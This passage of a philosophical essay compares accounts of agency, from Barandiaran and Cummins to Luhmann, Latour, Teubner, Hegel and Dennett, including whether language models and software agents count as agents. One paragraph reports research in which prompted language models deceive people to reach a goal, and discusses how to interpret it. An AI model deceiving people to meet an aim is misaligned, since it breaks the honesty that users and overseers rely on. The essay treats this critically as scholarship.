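Cummins thinks all three conditions depend on how an observer frames the case. If we treat the mother cat and her kittens as one system, the kitten's movement begins inside that system and serves one of its norms. The family then seems to satisfy the conditions, so the movement becomes the family's action. Cummins doesn't insist that this framing is right, but he argues that self-maintaining organisation can exist at several levels, including cells, bodies and groups, and that the verdict depends on which level we consider.

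In a footnote, he admits that a cat family may be a poor candidate for autonomy, which would weaken the example. It is a poor candidate by Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because the mother can survive without her young kittens, even though they depend on her. The definition might still allow other groupings, such as a termite colony whose members soon die when isolated. But whether the colony is an agent and whether a particular termite is an agent are different questions, and choosing which one to ask doesn't determine the answer to either.

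To support his view that the tremor belongs to a smaller system within the body, Cummins mentions a male praying mantis that goes on copulating after losing its head, though he admits that he got this example from a Tom Waits song. He is more troubled that Barandiaran and colleagues call the system a body in one place and a person in another. The body's needs can explain drinking, but not voting or going to the cinema. Many of us can also imagine replacing a limb with a prosthesis without changing the person.

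Barandiaran and colleagues could accept this correction and still deny that the tremor is an action. They say that an agent is not driven by modules inside it. If a local circuit produces the tremor, the woman is not its source in the sense they require, and the case fails their second condition as well as their third. But they are also willing to find norms in patterns of brain activity, so if an oscillation helped to sustain the processes that produce it, they would have to explain why it was not itself a small agent.

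Cummins also suspects that their definition is circular. It describes an agent as "capable of engaging in some modulations" of its interaction with the environment, but to say that something engages in modulation is already to treat it as a doer. This is awkward for them, because they criticise other definitions for taking action for granted. Their equations are not circular, however, since they include only a change in p that depends on the state S.

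Writing the equations involves a different kind of choice. We can treat the angle of a bird's wing as a condition that the bird sets, or as one more variable that the bird and the wind both affect. The second option may remove the asymmetry from the model. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this choice is often up to the modeller and that a principled rule would be better. Ideally, they say, someone could apply the definition almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables and find the system's boundary, its norms and whether it is an agent, but they do not claim to have achieved this.

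The broadest objection comes from Cummins, who finds nothing in a bacterium's swimming mechanism that warrants calling the bacterium an agent. In his view, we call it one because we know that swimming keeps the cell going, and because we briefly adopt the cell's perspective, from which sugar matters. He adds that no litmus test distinguishes goals a system generates from goals imposed on it. We can tell evolved machines from designed ones only by knowing their history.

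He is right about the swimming mechanism on its own. An engineer could put a similar sensor and switch in a toy boat, and that would not make the boat an agent under the three conditions. But Barandiaran and colleagues rely on how swimming helps maintain the cell, which someone could investigate without knowing the cell's history. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept that an engineer might create the conditions for an artificial system to start producing and sustaining itself. They see no contradiction in calling the result autonomous, so having had a designer does not disqualify a system.

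### Taking sides

Cummins concludes that we should separate autonomy from agency. In the enactive literature, a system is autonomous if its processes sustain one another and so maintain its identity. Cummins thinks we can ascribe autonomy with detachment, by applying criteria to what we observe. Flames and tornadoes might qualify, and he supposes that even an alien intelligence could recognise them as individuals. The observer still has to choose a timescale and a level of detail, because something that looks persistent over a minute may look fleeting over a year.

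He says that we "take sides" when we ascribe agency to a system. We treat some of what happens to it as better or worse for it, and in doing so we express some empathy, however slight. He thinks we can do this because we know striving from our own lives. He applies the same idea to groups, and considers the desires of protesters chanting together no less real than his own desire to win at tennis.

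Taking sides could mean wishing a system well or judging events by their effect on it. Ascribing agency doesn't require wishing the system well. A doctor treating an infection needs to know what benefits and harms the bacteria, and she hopes to harm them. She takes their side only in the second sense, and her sympathies don't determine what kills them. Cummins himself says that the value we recognise is "grounded in system identity", which brings him closer to Barandiaran and colleagues than his objections suggest.

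The two sides still disagree about whether survival is a standard that the cell has or one that we select. A cell produces heat as reliably as it maintains itself, yet nobody says that producing heat is its goal. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that the heat it gives off doesn't keep the cell's processes going, whereas food does. This explains why survival is special to the cell's organisation, but not yet why the cell *ought* to survive, even by its own standard. Cummins can therefore say that the "ought" comes from us.

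### Fortified ascription

Rohde and Stewart (2008), in *Ascriptional and 'genuine' autonomy*, look for a position between treating autonomy as a mere ascription and treating it as an observer-independent fact. They start from the ordinary idea that people can misjudge whether something is autonomous, which suggests that being autonomous differs from being judged so. But they also accept Maturana's view that scientists are observers whose own concepts shape what they find. They conclude that the distinction between ascribed and genuine autonomy does not hold in its strict form but remains useful.

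Rohde and Stewart propose starting from an ascription based on how a system appears, then developing a serious hypothesis about the mechanism that produces the appearance. If scientific study of the mechanism supports the original judgement, the result is a "fortified" ascription. The observer is still making a judgement, but bases it on more than behaviour. Rohde and Stewart present this as an advance on Dennett's intentional stance and on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation.

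Block imagined a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies in a table. Talking to it for longer would only strengthen the impression that it reasons, but someone who opened it and found the table would have grounds to stop attributing reasoning to it.

Rohde and Stewart also cite Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 computer model of the Baldwin effect, the influence of learning on the course of evolution. Some biologists had suspected that the effect was a disguised form of the discredited idea that offspring inherit what their parents learned. The model simulated a mechanism that needed no such inheritance, and Rohde and Stewart think this put the effect beyond doubt.

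Cummins doubts that mechanisms can establish so much. A programmer can write a procedure that imitates almost any process, but this doesn't show that the world works the same way. He thinks artificial intelligence and some branches of cognitive psychology gained a "veneer of objectivity" when researchers assumed that a theory of the mind was sound because a computer could run it. In his view, an appeal to mechanisms may satisfy those who already agree but is unlikely to convince sceptics.

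This is a fair warning about mechanisms that someone has only proposed. It is weaker once experiments have confirmed how a system works, as when a biologist disables a sensor and the cell stops finding food. But confirming the mechanism may not end the dispute. Engineers know exactly how a thermostat works, and people still disagree about whether it is an agent. Fortifying an ascription can correct mistakes about how a system works, but it can't establish which mechanisms are enough for agency.

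### Searching for agency inside the system

Two recent proposals try to say which features of a system's internal workings matter for agency. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, begin with the fact that a cell contains vast numbers of molecules but regulates itself through far fewer quantities. In a bacterium, for example, the level of one signalling protein summarises the chemical signals and controls the flagella. They call the summarising "internal coarse-graining", because the cell itself reduces many details to one quantity. They call the control "downward causation", because the summary constrains the parts, though they do not suppose this involves any new physical force.

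Horibe and Suzuki require both processes for agency. A rolling stone has neither. Watt's governor controls a steam engine with arms that rise as the engine speeds up and partly close a valve. Horibe and Suzuki say the governor constrains its parts but summarises nothing. They think large language models do both but are not agents, because people have trained them to meet external objectives. They count a bacterium as a minimal agent because it generates its own constraints and uses them to maintain its metabolism, and they place humans at the top of the scale.

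They also describe two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state that a system's own dynamics anticipate and the state that follows, and it can prompt the system to correct itself. The external gap is the difference between those dynamics and an observer's model of them. It would be strange if being an agent required the external gap, because a better model might close it without changing the system. Horibe and Suzuki anticipate this problem and say that the gap is not simply failed prediction. Even if a model matched perfectly, it would still matter whether the system had generated its own constraints or a designer had imposed them. But then whether the system is an agent no longer depends on the observer's model.

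Horibe and Suzuki draw part of their evidence from *E. coli*, which suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, before oxygen runs out. When experimenters reversed the usual connection between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved a weaker response. Horibe and Suzuki take this as a sign that the system reorganises itself in ways a fixed model would miss. But the lineage evolved this weaker response over many generations, without any single cell having to revise anything.

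An observer has to decide whether the system is the cell or the lineage. If evolution can shape a cell without making its goals external, Horibe and Suzuki need to explain why training makes a language model's goals external. They can answer that the cell's dynamics serve its own metabolism, but that answer is close to the normativity condition of Barandiaran and colleagues. The observer also chooses how to measure summarising and constraint, and Horibe and Suzuki concede that their measures "remain external evaluations".

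The other proposal sets a more modest goal. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Baccetti and colleagues look for something that every agent must have, without claiming that it is enough. They divide systems into three classes according to how an input I produces an output R, leaving aside random noise:

- In Class I, R is I multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on I, so the system has no memory.
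- In Class II, R = T[I], where T is a fixed rule that can take account of past inputs through an internal state.
- In Class III, the rule itself changes with the system's earlier outputs, so that T<sub>t+1</sub> = G(T<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t</sub>).

Kagan and colleagues think that only Class III systems can be agents. They compare a simulated thermostat with two simulated memristors, electrical components whose resistance depends on the current or voltage they have already received. One memristor follows a fixed rule. The other also adjusts its sensitivity and baseline according to slow averages of its own activity. Given a smoothly alternating input, the thermostat responds at once and in the same way each time. A graph of the first memristor's output against its input traces a loop, which indicates memory, and the loop stays the same from cycle to cycle. The second memristor's loop gradually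 drifts because its response to the same input is changing.

The thermostat in this simulation is unusual because it switches on and off at regular intervals whatever its input. Kagan and colleagues put ordinary on/off thermostats in Class I but list "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The toy thermostat that switched off at 22 degrees and on at 20 had memory, because at 21 degrees its output depended on which limit it had reached last. A thermostat's class therefore depends on details that the word "thermostat" does not specify, and an observer also has to decide what counts as its input and output.

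The line between Class II and Class III also depends on what we count as the device's rule. We can say that the second memristor changes its rule when it adjusts its sensitivity. But we can also count sensitivity as part of its internal state and describe the whole device with one larger rule that never changes, which would put it in Class II. Kagan and colleagues themselves call the changing rule a state variable. We could reserve "rule" for whatever changes slowly, but someone would have to decide how slowly it must change. Barandiaran and colleagues met the same difficulty when they separated the conditions of an interaction from its variables.

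Kagan and colleagues reject the view of Abel and colleagues because it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This states what the view implies without arguing against it. Kagan and colleagues could make a better argument from their simulations. Anyone who applies the same input to the two memristors will find that one response drifts and the other does not, however they classify the two devices.

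## Agency as a standing that societies grant

Kagan and colleagues' two memristors respond to an input in the same way whatever anyone calls them, but a company gains a new ability when a court accepts that it can sign contracts. Some sociologists, anthropologists and legal scholars think agency in general works as it does for companies. For them, the observer who matters is a community with shared rules about who counts as acting, rather than a biologist at a microscope or a statistician with a list of possible goals. This is the communal version of claim (c), that being an agent consists in being taken for one.

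Such rules have varied greatly. Teubner (2007) retells one case in *Rights of Non-humans?*. In 1522 a church court in Autun, France, tried the local rats for eating and destroying the barley crop. The court summoned the rats and appointed a lawyer, Barthélemy Chassenée, to defend them. He raised so many procedural points that the judges could not settle how much time to give the rats to appear. They adjourned indefinitely, and the rats won by default. Records survive of more than two hundred animal trials in Western Europe between the ninth and nineteenth centuries.

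### Luhmann on action and experience

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave this view its most systematic form by applying Maturana and Varela's idea of autopoiesis to society. Leydesdorff (2009) explains in *The Biological Metaphor of a Second-Order Observer and the Sociological Discourse* that Luhmann thought cells reproduce themselves through life and social systems through communication, with each message giving rise to others. In his theory, society consists of messages, and people are part of its surroundings. The observer is therefore a social system, such as a market or a legal system, rather than a particular person.

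Luhmann uses the word "selection" for anything that could have turned out otherwise. According to *Attribution (Zurechnung)*, an entry in the glossary *Unlocking Luhmann*, an observer who attributes a selection to a system sees an action, while one who attributes it to the system's environment sees what Luhmann calls experience, meaning that the system has only registered something settled elsewhere. Suppose a bank clerk turns down a loan. A customer who thinks the clerk made the decision herself sees an action, while one who thinks she only reported what the bank's rules require sees experience.

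Whether an event counts as action or experience can vary with time and point of view. The glossary entry adds that an attribution of action reflects the observer's view, not how the observed system reproduces itself. This is close to Maturana's position, but Luhmann also thinks that a society cannot leave the choice to each observer, because people who attribute events differently cannot form stable expectations of each other. The customer has to know whether to complain about the clerk or about the rules. Societies therefore need rules of attribution, and these rules change. People once attributed law to nature and political power to God's will, but now they attribute both to decisions.

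However, rules of attribution usually specify what to look for. If the bank's rules left the clerk free to approve the loan and she knew it, she made the decision, even if she persuades everyone that she had no choice. A community may choose to count only decisions of this kind as actions, but it can still be mistaken about whether she made one.

Leydesdorff objects that Luhmann took over the notion of observation without thinking enough about what it means in sociology. The people a sociologist studies are observers too, with their own views about who did what. Attribution can therefore affect the people it describes. A bacterium doesn't change when Maturana calls it purposeless, but a clerk whom everyone holds responsible for refusals may start to make her decisions more carefully.

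### Treating the other as free to choose

Two people walking towards each other in a narrow corridor can each step left or right, and what each should do depends on what the other does. Luhmann, following the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, calls this double contingency. Each side treats the other as free to choose and knows that the other does the same. Philosophers influenced by Hegel think each side must also recognise the other's standing.

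Teubner uses double contingency to explain why people personify things that are not human. When we cannot see how something works, we can stop asking what causes its behaviour and ask how it will respond to us. We assume that its choices depend on ours, as ours do on its. Usually we also assume that we can address it, and we credit it with freedom, understanding and plans. We remain uncertain, but we can make a move, watch the reply and adjust, as in Teubner's example of playing chess against the computer Deep Blue.

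Teubner notes that his view resembles Dennett's intentional stance, but Dennett's observer wants to predict a rational system, whereas Teubner's wants to know what to do next and need not assume that her partner is rational. Personification can therefore succeed more easily than Dennett's test, which can fail when the predictions go wrong. Teubner compares personification to prayer, in which a person addresses God and may take later events as an answer. The exchange can continue whether or not God exists. If an exchange can continue with nobody at the other end, its continuation does not show that anything there is acting.

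### Latour: whatever makes a difference

Luhmann allowed only human beings and social systems to count as actors. The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought this far too narrow. He pointed out that limiting action to humans with intentions rules out hammers, door closers and cats. In actor-network theory, which he helped to found, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what others do. A door closer qualifies because it shuts the door behind people who would have left it open. Krasmann applies the same idea to algorithms and says that agency requires no consciousness, motives or intention. Puzio, in *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model*, draws on Latour to argue that philosophers should stop looking for agency among the properties of an individual model.

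Latour's criterion for agency does not depend on attribution, although writers often group him with those who think agency is relational. Teubner quotes Latour's requirement that actors modify other actors in trials that can be listed by following an experimental protocol. An experimenter can unscrew a door closer and see whether people leave the door open. The door closer has this effect even if nobody has ever thought of it as an actor.

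The difficulty with Latour's criterion is that nearly everything meets it. The woman with Parkinson's disease may spill her tea because her hand shakes or because she tips the cup on purpose, and the tablecloth gets wet either way. The criterion helps a sociologist who wants to avoid deciding in advance which things matter in a situation, but she cannot use it to distinguish those that are doing something from those that merely have effects.

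### Agency in grammar

Linguistic anthropologists study how people attribute agency by listening to how they talk. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) draws on one of them, Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured". She saw no use in saying that someone has more, less or no agency. She thought researchers should study how society and culture shape agency in particular times and places, for instance by noting how people assign responsibility for events and describe their own and others' decisions.

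Timaite and Castelle cite Alessandro Duranti's study of Samoan, carried out in a village in Western Samoa, to show that case marking can sometimes reveal whom speakers see as an agent. In languages with ergative case marking, such as Samoan, speakers add a marker to "the boy" in "the boy threw the rock" but not in "the boy fell". English speakers use the same form in both sentences. They can also easily avoid naming an agent by using the passive, as in "mistakes were made".

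This is good evidence about ascription, because anthropologists can collect it without asking anyone for a theory of agency. It is weaker evidence about what agency is, because the marker goes with the subject of a transitive verb and so partly reflects grammar, not only the speaker's opinion. Also, if the boy's sister threw the rock, speakers who say that he threw it are wrong, whether or not they use the marker.

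Ahearn's objection to quantities also needs narrowing. MacDermott and colleagues' score for the mouse measures how well a goal predicts its moves, which they can calculate regardless of what anyone thinks of mice. Social standing also comes in degrees, since a child gains legal powers in stages. Teubner adopts a scale from the sociologist Werner Rammert that runs from causing effects, through being able to do otherwise, to acting intentionally. Anthropologists as a group do not seem committed to claim (c) either. In the *Agency* entry of the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, Vorhölter (2024) reports that they broadly define agency as the "socio-culturally mediated capacity to act". On that definition, culture shapes the capacity, but the capacity need not consist in anyone's opinion of it.

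### Companies, animals and programs in law

The idea that attribution creates actors is much more plausible in law. Luhmann described a company or a state as a chain of messages, not a group of people. The chain becomes an actor when its messages include a description of it as a single thing and people attribute decisions to that thing itself. On this account, a company's status as an actor consists in other market participants dealing with it as one, not in a mind or some other inner property.

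The same organisation can therefore be an actor in one setting and not in another. Teubner points out that early in the twentieth century, trade unions lacked the legal personality that companies already had. Some economists still regard a firm as only a bundle of contracts between individuals, while courts grant it constitutional rights. He expects animals and computer programs, too, to have standing in some institutions and not in others.

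Lawyers have adapted contract law to machines. Traditionally, a contract requires a meeting of minds, which is hard to find when a passenger buys a ticket from a machine on a streetcar. Some German jurists proposed that entering into a standard transaction was enough. Others kept the requirement but held that the passenger had to pay anyway, because he would otherwise profit unjustly from the ride. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act goes further by allowing two programs to form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs, not the programs themselves.

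Teubner sees opposite purposes in giving legal standing to animals and to software agents. Animal rights are meant to protect animals from people, while legal standing for software agents creates new centres of economic activity, from which people may then need protection. In the later *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (2018), he rejects full legal personhood for software agents and recommends a limited status for each type, fitted to its role and the risk it creates.

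### A licence to act

Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, turn this approach into a general theory. They define agency as a social status, "a socially granted license to issue actions", that an entity acquires in social practices and that others continue to monitor. They classify entities by the abilities people attribute to them and by their relative power in social networks, and hold that only some entities can grant agency. They ask when people start treating an AI system as an agent. An experiment by two of them found that users of the same chatbot differ on this.

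List argued that the success of the intentional stance is only evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is only evidence that someone can drive. Anicker and colleagues instead treat agency as a standing that societies grant, like the licence itself.

Timaite and Castelle share this view and ask how AI researchers came to think otherwise. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent" and read the most cited works. They traced each definition back to its sources and forward to works that cited it. They then picked a few typical definitions and compared them on a grid. Its two main dimensions, flexibility and accountability, come from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman.

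The grid records whether a definition places agency in an individual or spreads it over several people and things. It also records three kinds of flexibility: controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. It covers accountability too, which includes being open to praise or blame and being entitled or obliged to act.

All six definitions from the 1990s in their table include control and composition. Five place agency in the individual and mention neither anticipation nor any form of accountability. The sixth is by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many interacting agents. His agents anticipate one another, and an agent that benefits from another's action may be obliged to return the favour.

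Six hand-picked definitions cannot show how common an assumption is, and Timaite and Castelle do not claim to offer a complete survey. But *From Entity to Relation?* reviews 295 journal articles from information systems research and neighbouring fields, and also finds that relational accounts are under-represented in discussions of AI agency.

Timaite and Castelle then call the concept of agency in this research incoherent, if one takes accountability to be fundamental to agency. Their argument depends entirely on that condition, because someone who defines an agent without mentioning accountability may be defining something else. The grid also has no place for observers. Russell and Norvig appear in it among those who treat agency as an individual property, though their definition depends on how a thing "can be viewed".

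Timaite and Castelle make a similar complaint about experiments on deception by language models. In some of these, the researcher tells the model in the prompt that it wants to achieve a certain aim, then reports that it deceived someone to achieve it. They argue that a researcher who writes such a prompt already treats the model as obliged to follow instructions and able to anticipate other people's reactions. They conclude that language models are agents, but only for the researchers who ascribe these qualities to them. The prompt may well influence what the researcher calls the result, but it does not explain why the model produces a false statement that serves the aim, since a pocket calculator given the same instruction would not mislead anybody.

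### Moving the blame

Timaite and Castelle also suspect a commercial motive. If a company persuades the public that its product is an agent, people may blame the product for harm instead of those who built and sold it. They call this "agency washing" and think that granting legal personhood to AI systems would encourage it. In 1994, the sociologist Monica Casper had raised a similar worry about Latour's approach, arguing that attributing agency to things can draw attention away from human power and accountability. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, quoted on the website AI Myths, use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people and decisions behind an AI system. The word "agent" can also mislead people about the parts of a system. Boer and Sileno observe in *Anchoring Distributed Agency* that developers often describe components as agents even when a central program directs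 the whole workflow.

These arguments establish a motive and a risk, but whether blame shifts depends on the rules of liability. Teubner describes three positions that lawyers have taken on mistakes by a program. Some treat a mistake as an accident for which the owner is not liable. Others regard the program as a mere tool and hold the owner strictly liable. A third group compares the program to an employee, for whom an employer is responsible, and sets a standard of performance that others may expect of it. The owner can therefore escape liability when lawyers credit the program with no agency, as in the first position, and can still be liable when they treat it rather like an agent, as in the third.

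Giving programs a legal status might even make it easier to hold someone to account. FIDIS (2009), a report on new entities such as software agents and robots, describes an "accountability gap" that opens when these entities operate at a growing distance from the people they work for. Giving some of them legal duties is one way to fill the gap, because an injured person could then take legal action against them directly. But this would do the injured person little good unless the program had money or somebody else had to pay on its behalf.

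The phrase "agency washing" also creates a difficulty for Timaite and Castelle's own theory. Like "whitewashing", it implies a cover-up, in this case that the product is not really an agent. But if a company's campaign led courts and customers to consistently hold the product accountable, the product would be an agent under their theory. They could still call the arrangement unjust, but they could no longer call it a pretence.

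They might answer that the product could not truly be accountable, whatever people said. Their questions for users of AI agents suggest this answer. They ask whether it makes sense to blame a model that does not keep learning from what happens to it, whether its later explanations have much to do with how it produced its output, and whether anyone would give it a gift and expect one in return. The first two are good questions, but they concern what the model can do, so a community could not settle them by granting or refusing a status.

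### What a grant cannot supply

Others conclude from this that a system's abilities limit which grants of standing will last. Teubner partly agrees. He says persons in law are "not just fictions", because they have to connect a social system to real processes outside it. He also thinks people can interact successfully with only some of the things Latour would admit, such as adaptable programs and domesticated animals.

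*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) starts from abilities. A user gives an AI system a goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. A driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every turn, and it must sometimes avoid a collision with no time to consult anyone. Timaite and Castelle use driverless cars as an example of social licensing, since California has both granted and revoked permission for them. The two accounts are compatible if the first describes what the car can do and the second what it is allowed to do. When officials revoke a permit, the car loses its right to carry passengers on public roads, but it can still steer and brake as well as before. A car that could not reliably detect pedestrians, however, would be unlikely to keep its permit for long.

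The rats of Autun are a problem for the claim that a standing lasts only if its holder has the abilities to support it. Europeans tried animals for about a thousand years, although the animals could not understand the proceedings. The practice could last because people acted on the animals' behalf. Chassenée spoke for the rats as managers speak for a company, so the rats could win a lawsuit that they could not have argued themselves. Teubner, following Latour, describes such associations of humans and non-humans as hybrids that pool their skills. A community can therefore give almost anything a standing, provided that somebody is able to exercise it, but what the holder can do without such help depends on its own abilities.

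Attribution does explain more than accountability. Some actions, such as signing a contract, casting a vote or pleading guilty, exist only because a community has rules for them. Two programs can exchange the same messages with or without a law of contract, but one message counts as an offer and the other as an acceptance only where people recognize such a law. Claim (c) is close to the truth for these actions, as it is for banknotes.

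In most of the disputed cases, agency does not depend on a standing that a community grants. A diver can jump without a community's permission, and bacteria swam towards food long before there were any communities. If agency were always a granted standing, a driverless car would stop being an agent when officials withdrew its permit. But it could still brake for a dog on a private test track, and we would need another word for what it was doing.

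## Is reciprocal recognition part of every definition of agency?

An official can withdraw a driverless car's permit only because other people accept her authority to do so. If agency in general were also a status that communities grant, their members would need it before they could grant it, and they could presumably get it only from each other. Some philosophers accept this mutual dependence and conclude that nothing can be an agent alone. The strongest version of their view is that calling something an agent means recognising in it what we are ourselves, and that an agent is anything that can recognise us in the same way.

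Recognition here means treating another as an agent, not merely predicting what it will do. Higgins (2021), in *Inside the Canny Valley*, distinguishes it from identification, since we can identify anything. A birdwatcher can identify a heron through binoculars without interacting with it. Recognition is reciprocal when two people treat each other as agents, but one-way when a child apologises to a doll. Because we can offer one-way recognition to almost anything, the claim depends on requiring that the other party be able to return it.

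### Hegel's argument

The claim goes back to the chapter on self-consciousness in Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Webster (2026) reconstructs the argument in *Mutual Recognition in the Philosophy of Physics*. A self-conscious being takes itself to be complete in itself, but it is also aware of a world that is not itself. It first tries to remove this tension through what Hegel calls desire, treating the things around it as having no independence and consuming them to prove it. Someone who eats an apple shows that the apple was there for her. But she then needs another apple, so she depends on the things whose independence she wanted to deny.

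Hegel thinks a self-conscious person can be satisfied only by something that gives way to her of its own accord and still exists afterwards. Only another self-conscious being can do this, he thinks, because only such a being can revise its view of itself. When another person freely acknowledges her, someone she has not destroyed confirms her view of herself.

But the other person wants the same from her. Each demands recognition and refuses to give it, so they fight. If one of them dies, the survivor has nobody left to recognise her. If one gives in, they become lord and bondsman. The bondsman now recognises the lord, but his recognition is worthless to her because she regards him as a dependent creature. Hegel concludes that recognition has to be mutual, and that both parties must "recognize themselves as mutually recognizing one another".

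The argument against the lord is convincing, because we rightly discount praise from people paid to give it. But it shows only that she has failed to confirm her view of herself. She still acts when she gives orders or rides a horse, and the two of them were already acting when they fought, before either had recognised the other. Webster, quoting the Hegel scholar Stephen Houlgate, explains that Hegel uses this dramatic language to set out what follows logically from each way of conceiving oneself. Even so, the argument begins with a being that already has a view of itself and wants it confirmed, so it doesn't apply to a bacterium, which has no such view.

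Some philosophers doubt that the requirement of reciprocal recognition holds even for people. Higgins cites Dan Zahavi and others who think a basic kind of self-consciousness doesn't depend on other people. Higgins replies that this kind would belong to all sentient beings and would leave out what is distinctive about human life. That may be so, but animals could then be self-conscious without recognising anyone.

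### Pippin and Brandom on answering for what one does

The American philosophers Robert Pippin and Robert Brandom read Hegel's argument as a theory of norms. On their reading, to be an agent is to be answerable for what one does. Other people can ask for a reason, accept or reject it, and hold the agent to what she said. This answerability is a status that people have only when they treat one another as having it. Pippin adds that what a person has done depends on how others can understand her deed as well as on her private intention.

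Brandom explains the structure with the example of someone who wants to be a good chess player. She chooses whom to count as good, and can set the standard so low that anyone who knows the rules meets it or so high that only grandmasters do. But once she has set it, the people who meet it decide whether she is one of them. Neither she nor they can confer the status alone, and Brandom thinks being a self works similarly.

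The example shows how a status can be social without being arbitrary. It works well for authority, such as the right to have one's judgement of a game taken seriously, but less well for skill at chess. An unknown player who could beat the grandmasters is already good before they play her and find out. Answerability is also only partly social, because other people decide whether to ask her for reasons but not whether she had any.

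### Dennett's conditions for being a person

Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), names six conditions that a person must meet:

1. A person is rational.
2. Others can ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states to a person.
3. Whether something is a person depends partly on the stance others take towards it.
4. A person can reciprocate this stance.
5. A person can communicate in words.
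6. A person is conscious in a special way, which Dennett interprets as a kind of self-consciousness.

He thinks the first three conditions depend on each other and together define an intentional system, which is anything on which the intentional stance works. Reciprocity requires all three, language requires reciprocity, and the special kind of consciousness requires language.

Dennett compares being a person to being chic. Chic people are those who can get themselves considered chic by others who consider themselves chic. He says that being a person is "certainly something like that", but that if it were nothing more, we might have to reconsider the importance we give it.

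Dennett defines reciprocity as the ability to have beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. One of his correspondents had a dog that whimpered for his chair and, when that failed, scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have wanted him to believe that she wanted to go out, but Dennett points out that she may only have learned that scratching brings him to the door. He thinks a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure a predator away from her nest is a better case, since she has probably never trained that predator to follow her. Dennett counts the bird as meeting the condition even though her behaviour is instinctive and she need not think about the predator's beliefs.

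The bird has this ability without mutual recognition, since her trick works only if the fox does not recognise what she is doing. Dennett makes a similar point about people. Suppose a man's daughter breaks a piece of china, and he leaves it where his wife will see it. He wants to change what his wife believes, and he can succeed even if she never realises that he left it there. Dennett says that there has been "no mutual recognition" between them. If the man tells her instead, he intends her to recognise his intention to inform her. The philosopher Paul Grice made such an intention part of meaning something by one's words.

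Dennett therefore requires persons to be able to reciprocate, but not other intentional systems, which include chess computers and, within narrow limits, a potted ivy that grows round a corner towards the light. Whether his view supports the claim about recognition depends on whether we call only persons agents, or all intentional systems. If an agent is someone we can hold responsible, it must be able to reciprocate. If an agent is anything we can predict by treating it as rational, the ivy is a very simple agent and doesn't need to reciprocate.

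### "Life can only be known by life"

Cummins discusses the thesis, often defended and sometimes attributed to Jonas, that life can only be known by life. It holds that we recognise striving in others because we strive ourselves, and that a disembodied intellect could not recognise it. Evan Thompson argues that concepts such as organism and autopoiesis "are available only to an embodied mind" with experience of its own living body. Cummins infers that whoever ascribes agency to a system tacitly acknowledges sharing this striving with it.

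This thesis supports part of the claim, that an observer recognises in another what she is herself, but it does not require the other to recognise her in return. For example, a biologist may see her own striving in a bacterium even though the bacterium does not recognise anything in her.

The thesis is also about how we come to have the concept of an agent, which does not settle what an agent is. People probably learned about heat by feeling it on their skin, but an oven can be hot when nobody is near it. An observer may not even need a living body to detect agents. Orseau and colleagues imagined a machine observer that could tell a triangle heading for a balloon from one turning at walls. Thompson could answer that such a machine would find the goal without understanding that anything could matter to the triangle, but this is not much of a failing here, since nothing matters to a triangle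 on a screen.

### Wigner and his friend

Webster finds the same idea in QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics. QBists treat a quantum state as a summary of one user's personal probabilities for what she will experience next, whereas in most interpretations it describes a physical system.

The physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend who measures an electron in a sealed laboratory and sees a definite result, such as "up". Wigner is outside and has not yet asked her about it. Under textbook quantum theory, he describes the whole laboratory, including his friend, as being in a superposition of her having seen "up" and having seen "down". The two descriptions conflict if both are meant to describe the actual state of the laboratory. QBists reply that Wigner's quantum state expresses what he expects to hear and his friend's expresses what she has just found out, so neither describes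 the laboratory itself.

QBists often add that the Wigner's friend paradox disappears once Wigner treats his friend as an agent on an equal footing. Webster concedes that this isn't enough by itself, because someone who thinks quantum states describe the world can also regard the friend as an agent and still face the paradox. Resolving it requires the QBist reading of probability. But Webster argues that accepting this reading amounts to recognising other agents. If Wigner adopts an interpretation that lets him deny his friend's consciousness, he also allows others to deny his, which puts his own agency in doubt. Webster concludes that recognising other agents is "a constitutive feature of agency" for QBists.

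The conclusion doesn't follow. If Wigner's interpretation allows his friend to describe him as being in a superposition, he has endorsed a bad description of himself, but he can still act, for example by opening the laboratory door. Webster quotes the physicist Christopher Fuchs's definition of an agent, which doesn't mention recognition and requires only that an entity can act freely on the world outside it and that the consequences matter to it.

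Webster later draws on two Hegel scholars, Frederick Beiser and Robert Stern, to make a weaker claim: someone who denies a friend's consciousness misunderstands what it is to use quantum mechanics and limits her own free use of it. The reason given is that science depends on other people who build experiments and report results. This claim is more plausible, but it concerns how well someone understands and exercises her agency, not whether she has any.

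### Six accounts compared

The claim covers every definition of agency, so it is easy to test against the ones other researchers have proposed. The table lists Dennett twice because he sets different conditions for intentional systems and for persons.

| Definition | Does it include someone who recognises the agent? | Must recognition be mutual? |
|---|---|---|
| Barandiaran and colleagues | Absent. The conditions mention only the system, its environment and its norms. | No |
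| Russell and Norvig | Stated, as a viewer who can regard the thing as perceiving and acting. | No |
| Dennett on intentional systems | Presupposed, as someone who could take the intentional stance. | No |
| Dennett on persons | Stated, as others who take a stance towards the person. | The person must at least be able to reciprocate. |
| Orseau and colleagues | Stated, as an observer who calculates probabilities. | No |
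| Luhmann | Stated, as an observer who attributes an event to a system. | No |
| Pippin | Stated, as other agents who ask for and accept reasons. | Yes |

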